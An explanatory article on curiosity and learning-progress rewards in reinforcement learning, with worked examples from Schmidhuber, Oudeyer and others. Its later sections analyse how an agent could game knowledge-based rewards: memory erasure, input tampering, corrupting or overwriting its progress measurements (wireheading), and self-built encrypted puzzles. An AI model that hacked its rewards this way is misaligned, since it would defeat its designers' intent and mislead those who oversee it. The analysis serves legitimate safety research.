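# Curiosity and learning-progress rewards, and whether agents can manipulate their own state of knowledge to earn them

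## Rewards that depend on what an agent knows

A curiosity reward is a number that an artificial agent receives for meeting something new, for being wrong about what comes next, or for getting better at predicting it. Engineers add such rewards so that agents explore when the task gives them little guidance. Unlike a game score, which depends on what happens in the game, a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's own records. These may be a tally of the places it has visited, a predictive model, or a belief state (the probabilities it assigns to the ways the world might be). *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* (2018) calls such rewards knowledge-based, a label it takes from a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan.

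An agent whose reward depends on what it knows can raise that reward by learning about the world, as its designer intended. It might also raise it by changing its own records or by arranging in advance what it will learn. Researchers disagree about how serious this possibility is. Some think that rewarding learning progress already produces the right sort of curiosity, while others expect a strong enough optimiser to build puzzles for itself and collect the reward for solving them. There is also a formal argument that an ideal knowledge-seeker would gain nothing by deceiving itself.

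### A reward from the world and a reward from the belief state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximize the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 making the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Normally a designer writes the reward for the task, such as the points in a game or the distance to a goal. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes such an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment, meaning that it does not depend on what the agent has experienced there before.

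Agents struggle to learn when these rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores only after a long and exact sequence of moves, so an agent that begins by acting more or less at random never scores and has nothing to learn from. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave their agent an extra reward for unfamiliar screens. Within 50 million frames, it consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, most of which earlier agents had never seen. The total reward is usually a weighted sum, α times the curiosity reward plus β times the task reward.

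The two terms of that sum behave differently over time. A vending machine gives the same chocolate bar for the same coin every day, but Monday's newspaper is worth reading only once. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (2013), a study of learning systems in the brain, explains that the value of an intrinsic reward depends on the current state of the learner's model, while an extrinsic reward comes from the environment. The same event can therefore give a different intrinsic reward on two occasions, although nothing outside the agent has changed. By the time the agent has learned to look at whatever is most rewarding today, looking at it will have stopped being rewarding. The agent therefore generally cannot find an optimal policy that stays fixed, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas noted in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019).

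Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the agent's situation as the state of the world combined with the agent's belief about how the world works. The task reward is a function of states and actions, while the curiosity reward is a function of the belief. After each step, the world moves to its next state and the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

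On this description, the agent's actions can alter its belief just as they can alter the position of a robot arm, and a reward that is a function of the belief gives the agent a reason to do so. This is harmless in the formalism of Caron and colleagues, because the belief changes only through honest updating on observed events. An agent that runs on a physical computer, in a world it can rearrange, may be able to change its belief in other ways.

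### Five families of reward

The novelty bonus needs the least machinery. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent has been in state s. Then

novelty bonus = 1 / √N(s)

and the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root has a reason behind it: as Bellemare and colleagues point out, statistical uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks at just that rate as visits accumulate. Other versions exist. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use the negative logarithm of the state's share of all visits, which also falls as a place becomes familiar.

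Counting visits to each state doesn't work when the states are camera images, because images rarely repeat exactly and every count stays near zero. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They take a model that assigns probabilities to images and measure how much training it once more on an image raises that image's probability. If the probability is ρ before the update and ρ′ after it, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). For example, if the update raises the probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, which is like having seen the image about twice.

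A prediction-error reward pays the agent for being wrong. The agent forecasts its next observation, the observation arrives, and the reward is the distance between the two:

prediction error = ‖ forecast − observation ‖²

This reward takes little computation, but it relies on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) says that his first curious agents, which used this reward in 1990, were designed on that assumption.

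Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Write p_old(θ) for the probability of hypothesis θ before the observation and p_new(θ) for its probability afterwards. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old:

information gain = Σ p_new(θ) · log₂ [ p_new(θ) / p_old(θ) ]

Suppose a detective has four equally likely suspects and an alibi clears two of them. The probability of each remaining suspect doubles from ¼ to ½, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1, so the information gain is one bit. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds this gain to the task reward of simulated robots, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. Psychologists call the same quantity Bayesian surprise. According to *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013), Itti and Baldi, who introduced that name, also gave it a unit called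 the "wow", which corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a model.

Learning progress sets two errors side by side. If e_old is the agent's error on some event before it has taken in a new piece of experience and e_new its error on the same event afterwards, then

learning progress = e_old − e_new

An error that stays the same earns no reward, whether it is large or small. The measure is hard to use in rich environments because, as Aubret and colleagues observe, the measured drop in error depends on a few recent interactions and on how efficiently the model happened to update.

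Compression progress carries the same idea over to the agent's whole past. A model that predicts data well can also store the data in fewer bits, because only the mispredicted parts need spelling out. Let L(model, history) be the number of bits it takes to store everything the agent has observed so far with the help of a given model. Then

compression progress = L(old model, history) − L(new model, history)

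Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, which can be written as a very short piece of code and greatly shortens any record of falling apples. He also requires the agent to keep its entire raw history and to test the old and new models on the same history.

These quantities are closely related. Bellemare and colleagues define a prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, which they call a variant of compression progress. They prove for a broad class of models that information gain is never larger than prediction gain, which is never larger than 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count. For the image above, the prediction gain is about 0.41 (in natural logarithms) and the novelty bonus is about 0.72. Houthooft and colleagues show that under ideal updating, compression progress equals the information-gain formula with the old and new beliefs exchanged. In their experiments, the choice between the two made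 no significant difference. The similarity holds for small changes of belief, but the five rewards diverge in unfavorable environments.

### Three screens

Schmidhuber calls it boring for an agent to sit in the dark, where it has nothing left to predict, or in front of white noise, which it cannot predict. The comparison is more useful with a third case, in which the agent watches a screen with something on it to learn.

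Each screen shows a row of eight black or white tiles for ten frames per session, so the agent guesses 80 tiles per screen each session. On the fixed picture, the row never changes. On the learnable pattern, each tile's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three tiles can be coloured in eight ways, so the rule has eight entries. We assume all eight cases occur equally often. On the noise screen, each tile is randomly black or white with equal probability, and the agent already believes this.

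The agent revises its model only between sessions. Where it knows nothing, it guesses and is wrong half the time. It learns the fixed picture after one session. It learns the rule more slowly, working out four entries after the first session, two after the second, and one each after the third and fourth. Each cell below gives the rewards for sessions one to four.

| | Fixed picture | Learnable pattern | Random noise |
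|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses out of 80, which is also the prediction-error reward | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Novelty bonus (counting visits to the screen) | 1.00, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 |
| Information gain, in bits | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Learning progress (fall in wrong guesses) | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
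| Compression progress, in bits saved | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 40, 30, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the information-gain row, eight unknown tiles, or eight unknown entries in a rule, allow 256 possibilities, which is eight bits of uncertainty. An agent gains all eight bits at once from the fixed picture and in four portions from the pattern.

For the compression row, the pattern's record holds 160 tiles after session two. The old model contains half of the rule, so it needs one bit for each of the other 80 tiles. The new model contains three quarters of the rule and needs only 40 bits. This saves 40 bits, ignoring the few needed to write down the rule itself.

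Only the prediction-error reward is highest for the noise, which earns 160 over the four sessions against 75 for the pattern and would continue to earn 40 per session indefinitely. The novelty bonus is the same for all the screens because it depends only on the number of visits, not on what the agent learned from them. An agent that counted individual frames instead of screens would do even worse, because most frames of noise would be new to it and the bonus there would stay high.

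Under compression progress, the reward for a discovery is proportional to the length of the record it shortens. An agent that worked out the whole rule after session one would save 80 bits. If it waited until after session four, it would save 320 bits for the same eight entries. Discounting favors earlier discovery, since a late reward counts for less, but an agent's total reward can still depend on when it chooses to understand something.

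For simplicity, this example assumes that the agent learns the pattern gradually and doesn't suspect a hidden rule behind the noise. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would learn the whole rule from the first couple of frames, so its information gain on the pattern would be 8, 0, 0, 0. An agent that still suspected a hidden rule behind the noise would gain a little information from the noise until it had ruled out the candidate rules.

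### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance

The agent mispredicts tiles in the pattern because it has not yet learned the rule, which more data will fix, but it mispredicts tiles in the noise because they are random, and no amount of data will help. Statisticians call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric. Schmidhuber gave up the prediction-error reward in 1991 because it does not distinguish between the two. An agent rewarded for error seeks out whatever stays unpredictable, a failure now known as the noisy-TV problem.

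*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) gives an equation that splits the surprise of an observation, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, into the change in belief that it causes and the uncertainty that would have remained even if that change had already been made. In the first frame of the fixed picture, the agent gives each tile even odds of being black or white, so each tile carries one bit of surprise. That whole bit is change in belief, because the agent now knows what the tile looks like. A tile of noise also carries one bit of surprise, but none of it is change in belief. An agent rewarded for surprise earns the same from both tiles. When the fixed picture appears again, its surprise has dropped to zero because the agent has already updated its belief.

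*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (2016) describes how Itti and Baldi made the same point with what they called the snow-screen paradox. Television static is about as improbable, pixel by pixel, as a picture can be, but once a viewer has recognised it as static, seeing more of it does not change her beliefs.

Caron and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents. Bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment behaves, while bonuses that also reflect chance need not. The proof applies to exact information gain, but practical agents compute cruder versions. Mantiuk and colleagues put agents in a grid with ordinary floor, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which a step led somewhere at random. The agent rewarded for information gain, computed from a table of outcome counts, explored more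 thoroughly than the others. It also kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava, probably because each random slip still changes the frequencies in the table a little, so the reward for stepping on ice shrinks slowly.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a regularity as noise. The digits of π follow from a short program, Schmidhuber notes, but their frequencies match those of random digits, so a learner that only tracks frequencies will never predict them better than by guessing. It makes no learning progress and moves on, missing a regularity that a better learner would have found. Whether an uncertainty counts as ignorance or as chance depends on the hypotheses the agent can consider, so even an accurate knowledge-based reward is relative to the agent that earns it.

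### Curiosity in people

Machine learning took the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology, where it means doing an activity for its own sake. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* (2015) contrasts this with acting to get food or avoid pain. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two pupils who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. In machine learning, the term means only that the agent's own machinery generates the reward, and does not imply that the agent enjoys anything.

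Most of the formulas above draw on two psychological ideas. One, that unfamiliar things prompt exploration, goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, and Mantiuk and colleagues cite his 1950 work for it. The novelty bonus turns this idea almost directly into a formula.

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) summarises George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation caused by the difference between what a person knows and what she wants to know. A little knowledge can strengthen the feeling by raising questions she had not thought to ask, and the feeling subsides as she learns more. Curiosity therefore rises and then falls as uncertainty grows, in an inverted U. Meng and Cui note that many artificial rewards lack this shape and keep increasing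 with novelty, so engineers have to cap them or switch to rewarding learning progress.

A person can close an information gap by finding out the answer or by ceasing to want it. None of the five formulas contains a term for what the agent wants to know, so only people can close the gap in the second way.

### Four routes of self-manipulation

Self-manipulation means raising a knowledge-based reward by interfering with the chain from the world to the reward. An agent can interfere in four places: its inputs, its memory or model, the measurement, and the part of the world it is about to examine.

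An agent that controls its own inputs can keep giving itself new observations that tell it nothing about its environment. A mild form of this is pointing its camera at static. The extreme form is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Prediction-error rewards are the most vulnerable to this. If the agent in the example could pipe the noise screen into its view of the other two screens, it would collect 40 from each of them in every session.

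An agent can also regain rewards by erasing its memory or damaging its model, much as a reader who has forgotten the murderer can enjoy a detective novel again. If it resets a visit count to zero, it gets the full novelty bonus on the next visit. If it wipes the eight entries of the rule, it can earn the eight bits of information gain a second time. Under a prediction-error reward it doesn't even need to relearn anything, because it earns 40 a session instead of nothing for as long as its model stays damaged. Learning progress is harder to exploit this way. Forgetting the rule raises the number of wrong guesses from 0 to 40, which counts as progress of minus 40, and relearning only earns the 40 back. The agent therefore comes out ahead only if the designer has set the reward not to penalize losses. Schmidhuber's rule that the agent should store everything protects the raw record, but does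 not by itself protect the model built from it.

An agent can earn progress rewards without learning by corrupting the measurement of its knowledge. A pupil does something similar when she fails the September test on purpose so that the June test will show more improvement. Progress rewards are vulnerable to this because they depend on the difference between an earlier error and a later one, and an agent can widen that difference by raising the earlier error as well as by lowering the later one. An agent free to choose its test material could take its old error from the noise screen (40 wrong) and its new error from the fixed picture (none wrong), and earn 40 points of progress without learning anything. Schmidhuber's requirement that both models be tested on the same data rules out that swap, but it does not stop an agent from performing badly on the earlier test or overwriting the stored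 score. Overwriting the score is a clear case of wireheading, the general name for tampering with the process that produces a reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The remaining route is for the agent to create something in the world to discover, without altering its senses, memory or measurements. A person who shuffles a pack of cards and turns them over one at a time gains about 226 bits of true information, and she can repeat this as often as she likes. Whether an agent would be rewarded for doing the same depends on what its hypotheses are about. Houthooft and colleagues, like Caron and colleagues, reward information about how the world behaves, and the order of one particular pack provides almost none. A reward for reducing uncertainty about the present state of the world could be earned with every shuffle. To earn a reward for learning progress, the agent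 would have to create something with a regularity it could learn.

Staging may not be cheating. Schmidhuber defines curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" data with regularities the observer does not yet know. His examples include both a composer who makes such data and a physicist who sets up an experiment to produce it.

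## The case for rewarding learning progress

As the three screens showed, an agent rewarded only for improving earns nothing from what it has mastered or from pure noise, so both become boring. It earns reward only from things it doesn't yet understand but can learn, and these change as it learns. Schmidhuber adds a practical kind of boredom, in which the agent should also drop a subject it could learn if the same effort would bring more progress elsewhere.

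Schmidhuber used data compression to build a general theory of curiosity on this idea. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, had the more practical aim of making a robot that would start with easy things and move on to harder ones without a human planning the sequence.

### Rewarding a shorter history

Schmidhuber's agent has a controller, which chooses actions, and a compressor, which looks for short descriptions of what the agent has observed. The two run side by side, and the compressor repeats the same loop for as long as the agent lives:

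1. Store the entire raw history of observations, actions and rewards.
2. Count the bits that the current compressor needs to encode this history.
3. Train the compressor on the history, in the hope of finding regularities it had missed.
4. Count the bits that the improved compressor needs for the same history.
5. Give the controller the difference as its reward.

Suppose a record of falling objects takes 6,000 bits to store, and the compressor then learns the law of gravity. If the record now takes 4,500 bits, including the bits that describe the law, the controller receives a reward of 1,500. Observing more falling objects earns no further reward for learning the law, because the old and new compressors will then both contain it.

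Schmidhuber thinks storing everything is feasible. A human life rarely lasts much longer than 3 billion seconds. By his estimate, half of the brain's synapses could hold about 100,000 bits for each of those seconds, comparable to the data rate of a film with reasonable resolution.

A harder problem is that the reward can arrive long after the action that led to it, since testing and training a compressor takes time. The controller must work out which past actions earned the reward and anticipate that a rewarding subject will stop being rewarding. Schmidhuber concedes that standard reinforcement learning methods are not guaranteed to do this well.

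His 1991 system handled noise with an extra network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise kept giving the predictor very different targets, but these barely changed it in the long run. Once the extra network learned this, noise would bring the controller little reward.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human culture. He calls an observation beautiful to a particular observer to the extent that the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits it needs is falling. A beautiful face or proof can therefore become boring once the observer has nothing left to discover in it.

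Science is the easiest case. Newton's law of gravity saved bits, and Einstein's general relativity saved more by explaining many of the deviations from Newton's predictions. In music, a listener prefers a song with a pattern she is about to pick up over one she has just heard ten times or one so strange that she can find no order in it. Schmidhuber suggests that this is why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't. A joke, on his account, joins familiar ideas through a connection the listener had not noticed, so the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the separate parts did. He also recalls learning to juggle after the age of 25 and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

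Science differs from art mainly in that scientists formally state the new regularities they find, while someone looking at a painting may feel that she is learning without being able to say what.

Schmidhuber calls this evidence anecdotal and proposes experiments on people to test the idea more rigorously. His account also fits the examples rather easily, because nobody can inspect a listener's compressor. If she enjoys a song, one can always say that it contained a regularity she was ready to learn. He sets aside songs people love for reminding them of a first kiss, which is reasonable but gives defenders of the theory another way to explain counterexamples. The examples make the principle plausible as an account of human curiosity, but they don't test it. The case for using it in machines depends on results from machines that use it.

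### Regions and slopes

A robot can't re-encode its whole life after every movement. With less computation, it can keep a running average of its prediction errors and count any fall in the average as progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain why this goes wrong. A robot could bump into walls at random, where its errors are high, and then stop and stare at a wall, where they are low. The average falls, the robot is rewarded, and it can go back to bumping into walls. This is the swap between the noise screen and the fixed picture from the earlier example, and a simple robot could find it by chance without understanding its own reward.

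The remedy is to compare errors only between similar situations. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the full algorithm. The robot begins with a single region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has too many examples (more than 250 in Oudeyer and Kaplan's version), the robot splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors, and a new region inherits the error list of the region it came from.

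After each action, the robot adds the latest error to the list for that region. It averages roughly the last 25 errors and compares the result with the same average 15 errors earlier:

progress in a region = earlier average error − latest average error

To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, looks up the region each one falls in, and picks the one whose region shows the most progress. It occasionally acts at random, which lets it detect progress in regions it has neglected. To keep the results easy to interpret, Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot consider only the progress it expected from its next action. The robot therefore cannot plan to do badly now to improve later.

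In this invented example, a robot learns to predict the positions of three toys in sessions of equal length. The first toy jumps to the robot whenever the robot makes a sound, so its position is easy to predict. The second stays still, and the robot must learn how its wheels change the distance between them. The third moves at random. For simplicity, progress on a toy is the error in the previous session with it minus the error in the latest one, and the robot never acts at random. The robot starts with two sessions on each toy. From the first session to the second, its error falls from 50 to 30 on the jumping toy and from 60 to 54 on the still toy, and stays at 50 on the random toy.

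| Session | Toy practised | Error in that session | Latest progress: jumping | Latest progress: still | Latest progress: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | each toy twice | 30, 54 and 50 at the end | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | jumping | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | jumping | 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | jumping | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | still | 46 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | still | 36 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | still | 26 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
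| 13 | still | 18 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 14 | still | 12 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | still | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | jumping | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Without being told which toy is easy, the robot practises the easy toy until it has almost mastered it, moves to the harder one, and never returns to the random one. A robot that always chose the toy with the largest error would practise the still toy once, reducing that error to 46, and then use only the random toy.

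Oudeyer and colleagues ran the full algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot in much the same situation. The pitch of the robot's sound determined whether the toy jumped to it, stopped or moved at random. The robot made all sorts of sounds for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, and later on those that made it stop. At first it predicted the distance to a stationary toy less accurately than a robot that acted at random, because a third of the random robot's actions happened to involve that toy. It overtook the random robot after about 3,000 actions, and over 100 simulations it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times faster. It also outperformed a robot that sought out its largest errors.

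The experimenters had built a world with one part that was easy to learn, one that was harder and one that was impossible to learn, neatly divided by pitch, so the result mainly shows that the algorithm works where its assumptions hold. They also put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite and bash. It also began with what was easy to learn and moved on to harder things.

### Whether past progress predicts future progress

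The algorithm measures how much the robot has just improved, but the best choice of toy depends on how much the robot would improve if it kept practising. In the run above, the switch in session 10 worked because the old figure of 6 predicted the next figure, 8, fairly well. If the still toy had required five sessions of practice before any improvement, its measured progress would have been 0, the same as the random toy's, and the robot would have returned to it only through a random action.

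Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when such a forecast is justified. They treat an object as a string of bits and consider the shortest program that can produce it within a given running time. With very little time, the best program may just contain the whole string and print it. With more time, a shorter program that needs more computation may be able to finish, so the shortest length drops. Each drop is a breakthrough in compression, and the forecast is about whether more will follow those seen so far.

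Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that this depends mainly on how long ago the last drop was. If s is the stagnation length, the distance between the last drop and the present, then

probability of another drop ≈ 2^(−s)

so each further unit of stagnation halves the chance. The expected number of bits still to be saved shrinks at the same rate. The formula omits a correction that depends on the logarithm of the string's length, so it is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with that logarithm.

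The result also depends on what sort of strings the world contains. The formula holds if strings come from random typing (the length prior), and also if they are the output of randomly typed programs (the algorithmic prior), which makes orderly strings more common. If further compression could save at most 41 bits, another drop is about 40 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected saving is about 410 times as large. A third option, the speed prior, makes strings rarer if they take a long time to compute. Under this prior, the chance of a further drop is close to zero, however recent the last one was. Past progress is therefore a good guide to future progress only in some worlds.

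The proofs measure time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting, and which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Most of the running times involved are physically impossible, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, with a limit of 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million string-rewriting programs called 2-Tag systems, 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck, and 34 million starting patterns of Rule 110, which colours a row of cells by a rule of the same form as the learnable tile pattern described earlier. Where several programs produced the same output at different speeds, the two could trace how the output's shortest description shrank as more time became available. In all three systems, the longer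 it had been since the description last shrank, the less it could still shrink on average.

This result supports the robot's habit of staying with activities where it has recently made progress and leaving those where progress has stalled. It gives less support to choosing the activity with the fastest progress. In the theory, the size of past breakthroughs hardly matters once one knows how recent they are, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that this departs from methods in Oudeyer's tradition. After session 9 in the run above, the latest sessions with the jumping toy and the still toy had both brought progress, so the result would give little reason to prefer either toy.

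The theory also describes the best compression possible at each running time, whereas a real learner can stall because its learning method is poor. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect the whole history of progress to matter in richly structured subjects such as biology or the weather, where one discovery tends to raise the next question. They have not yet found a way to describe such subjects formally.

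### Learning progress with language models

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used learning progress to choose which goals a small language model should practise in a text game. The goals ranged from picking up an object to growing a carnivore, which takes several earlier steps. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the room lacked something the task required, and only 0.1% involved carnivores.

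With so many goals, an agent can't try each one often enough to measure how fast it is improving. Gaven and colleagues trained a second copy of the language model to read a goal and estimate how likely the agent was to achieve it. They also kept older versions of this estimator and measured progress on a goal as the difference between the old and current estimates. The model represents similar sentences in similar ways, so practice at growing one plant also updates the estimates for other plants. The estimator replaces the regions, so nobody has to draw their boundaries.

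After 500,000 attempts, this was the only method without expert-made groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. A method that used expert-made groups learned faster because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which it could quickly abandon. On goals outside the training set, the estimated chance of success was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked every goal separately. Gaven and colleagues say they use past progress as a stand-in for future progress, and they warn against extending results from a small model in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

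The measure of learning progress in *MAGELLAN* counts losses as well as gains, so a goal the agent is forgetting also gets a high score. This is useful because the agent then goes back and practises it. If the score were used as a reward, however, an agent would be rewarded once for forgetting something and again for relearning it. The agent in *MAGELLAN* has no reason to do this, because it is rewarded for achieving the goal and the score only determines which goal comes next.

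Rewarding learning progress worked less well in a similar game. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one language model predicts what will happen in the game, another writes hypotheses in plain English to help it, and a small neural network explores to collect evidence. Levy and colleagues tried several rewards for the explorer and measured how much the predictions improved throughout training. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions the whole time, and 0 would mean no improvement over predicting without hypotheses.

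| What guided the explorer | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress within hand-made groups of events | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Learning progress on single events | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Learning progress on single events was too noisy a signal, and the explorer rewarded for it spent most of its time just moving from object to object. Grouping the events helped a lot, as Oudeyer and Kaplan would have predicted, although the grouped version's lead over random actions is small compared with the variation between runs. The older prediction-error reward did best. The game follows fixed rules, so there was no noise to trap the explorer. The harder events also had longer descriptions, which were harder for the language model to predict,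 so rewarding errors led the explorer to those events. Levy and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold in more complex environments. Learning progress is worth the extra work only where there is noise to avoid and something groups the agent's experiences sensibly.

### A limited learner, an honest score and a given world

Schmidhuber's argument is about learners with limited computing power. An ideal learning algorithm with unlimited time, he notes, would find out for itself whether curiosity was useful. Building curiosity in spares a limited agent that work, provided that understanding the past helps with the future. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. The reward also requires a learner that can still improve, because a compressor that always found the shortest possible description would gain nothing by going back over old data.

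These researchers also all assume that the agent can't tamper with how its error is measured. Oudeyer's simulated robot can set the speed of two wheels and the pitch of a sound, but it can't edit the list of its errors. In *MAGELLAN*, the program that runs the game decides whether the agent has succeeded. Schmidhuber keeps the compressor separate from the controller, but he also suggests giving the same goal to a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. The separation would need some further protection in such an agent.

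The remaining assumption is that the agent mostly learns about a world it did not make. The experimenters decided how the toys would respond to each pitch, and Gaven and colleagues supplied the list of goals. Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity also lets agents create their own material, but this is hard for a limited agent. He says he made hundreds of failed attempts before finding the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings. An agent could earn the reward more easily if it could produce hidden regularities with little effort, for instance by encrypting a simple file and later working out how to decode it.

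## The case that a curious agent would build puzzles for itself

Schmidhuber presented compression progress on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported that his examples included an artist who could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected during the questions. He recounted the exchange in a talk at Stanford, *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016). In his telling, Schmidhuber had offered compression progress as the one goal an AI would need, since science and art both help to compress what we observe. Yudkowsky agreed that science does this, but said a device could produce far more compression progress by encrypting a regular stream of ones and zeros and then revealing the key. Once the key was revealed,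 a long, random-looking record would shrink to almost nothing, and the device could start again with a new key.

This account comes only from Yudkowsky's side. The New Atlantis doesn't mention the exchange, and it describes the talk as a theory of how people think, not as a proposal for what an AI should want. It is unclear whether or how Schmidhuber replied. He doesn't seem to have changed the theory, since the version in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) still rewards the "active creation or discovery" of new patterns.

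### A million encrypted ones

The figures in this example are illustrative. The agent builds a device that picks a random 256-bit key and keeps it hidden. The device then encrypts a message of one million ones with a stream cipher. The cipher stretches the key into a long random-looking string and flips each bit of the message where the string has a one. If the string begins 0110, the first four bits of the message change from 1111 to 1001.

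The agent records the encrypted stream. It knows how the cipher works and what the message is, but without the key it can't find any pattern, so the record takes up 1,000,000 bits. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now throw away its copy of the stream and keep the key, along with a program that encrypts a million ones. If the program takes 5,000 bits, then

compression progress = 1,000,000 − 256 − 5,000 = 994,744 bits

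In the second round the agent already has the program, so it saves 999,744 bits. After ten rounds it has earned 9,992,440 bits in total. In the earlier example, the agent earned 1,500 bits from the law of gravity and could do so only once.

Hardly anything could earn the agent more reward. An agent never needs more than one bit to store one bit, so it can't save more bits than it has received, and from the second round onwards the device yields 99.97% of that limit. Ordinary experience yields far less, because the agent can already predict much of what it sees, and much of the rest is noise.

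The agent hasn't tampered with itself. Its senses work, it keeps its raw history until it has a shorter exact description, and it tests the old and new compressors on the same data, as Schmidhuber requires. The new compressor can shorten a stream that the old one could not. The agent has only arranged what it will discover. It must avoid seeing the key in advance, because it could then compress the stream as it arrived and would make no progress later. It can do this by having a machine pick keys at random.

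### A reward for lacking computing time

Suppose a reasoner has unlimited time and knows the cipher and the message. Before the device starts, it is uncertain only about the key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or 256 bits of uncertainty. Once the first few hundred bits of the stream have arrived, the reasoner tries every key and finds the one that fits. It can then predict the rest of the stream, so it learns nothing from the reveal.

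So at most 256 of the million bits reflect ignorance of the world, and even those concern a number the agent had the device generate. The other 999,744 reflect the agent's inability to search about 10⁷⁷ keys. The device produces reward by creating a problem too hard for the agent to solve and then revealing the answer.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that fits this case. It concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can reliably tell from true randomness. Cryptographers believe that these generators exist but have not proved it. A good stream cipher contains one, with the key as its seed. The paper takes the best description of the data that an observer with limited time could use and divides it into a model and the bits that the model leaves unexplained. The length of the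 model measures the structure in the data, which the paper calls epiplexity, and the number of unexplained bits measures the randomness.

The output of a generator that stretches k bits into n bits has only k bits of Shannon entropy, which is the uncertainty of an observer with unlimited time. To an observer with limited time, almost all n bits look random. The epiplexity, or the structure this limited observer can learn, is little more than a constant, however long the output is. The device's output therefore has 256 bits of real uncertainty, about a million bits of apparent randomness and hardly any structure to learn.

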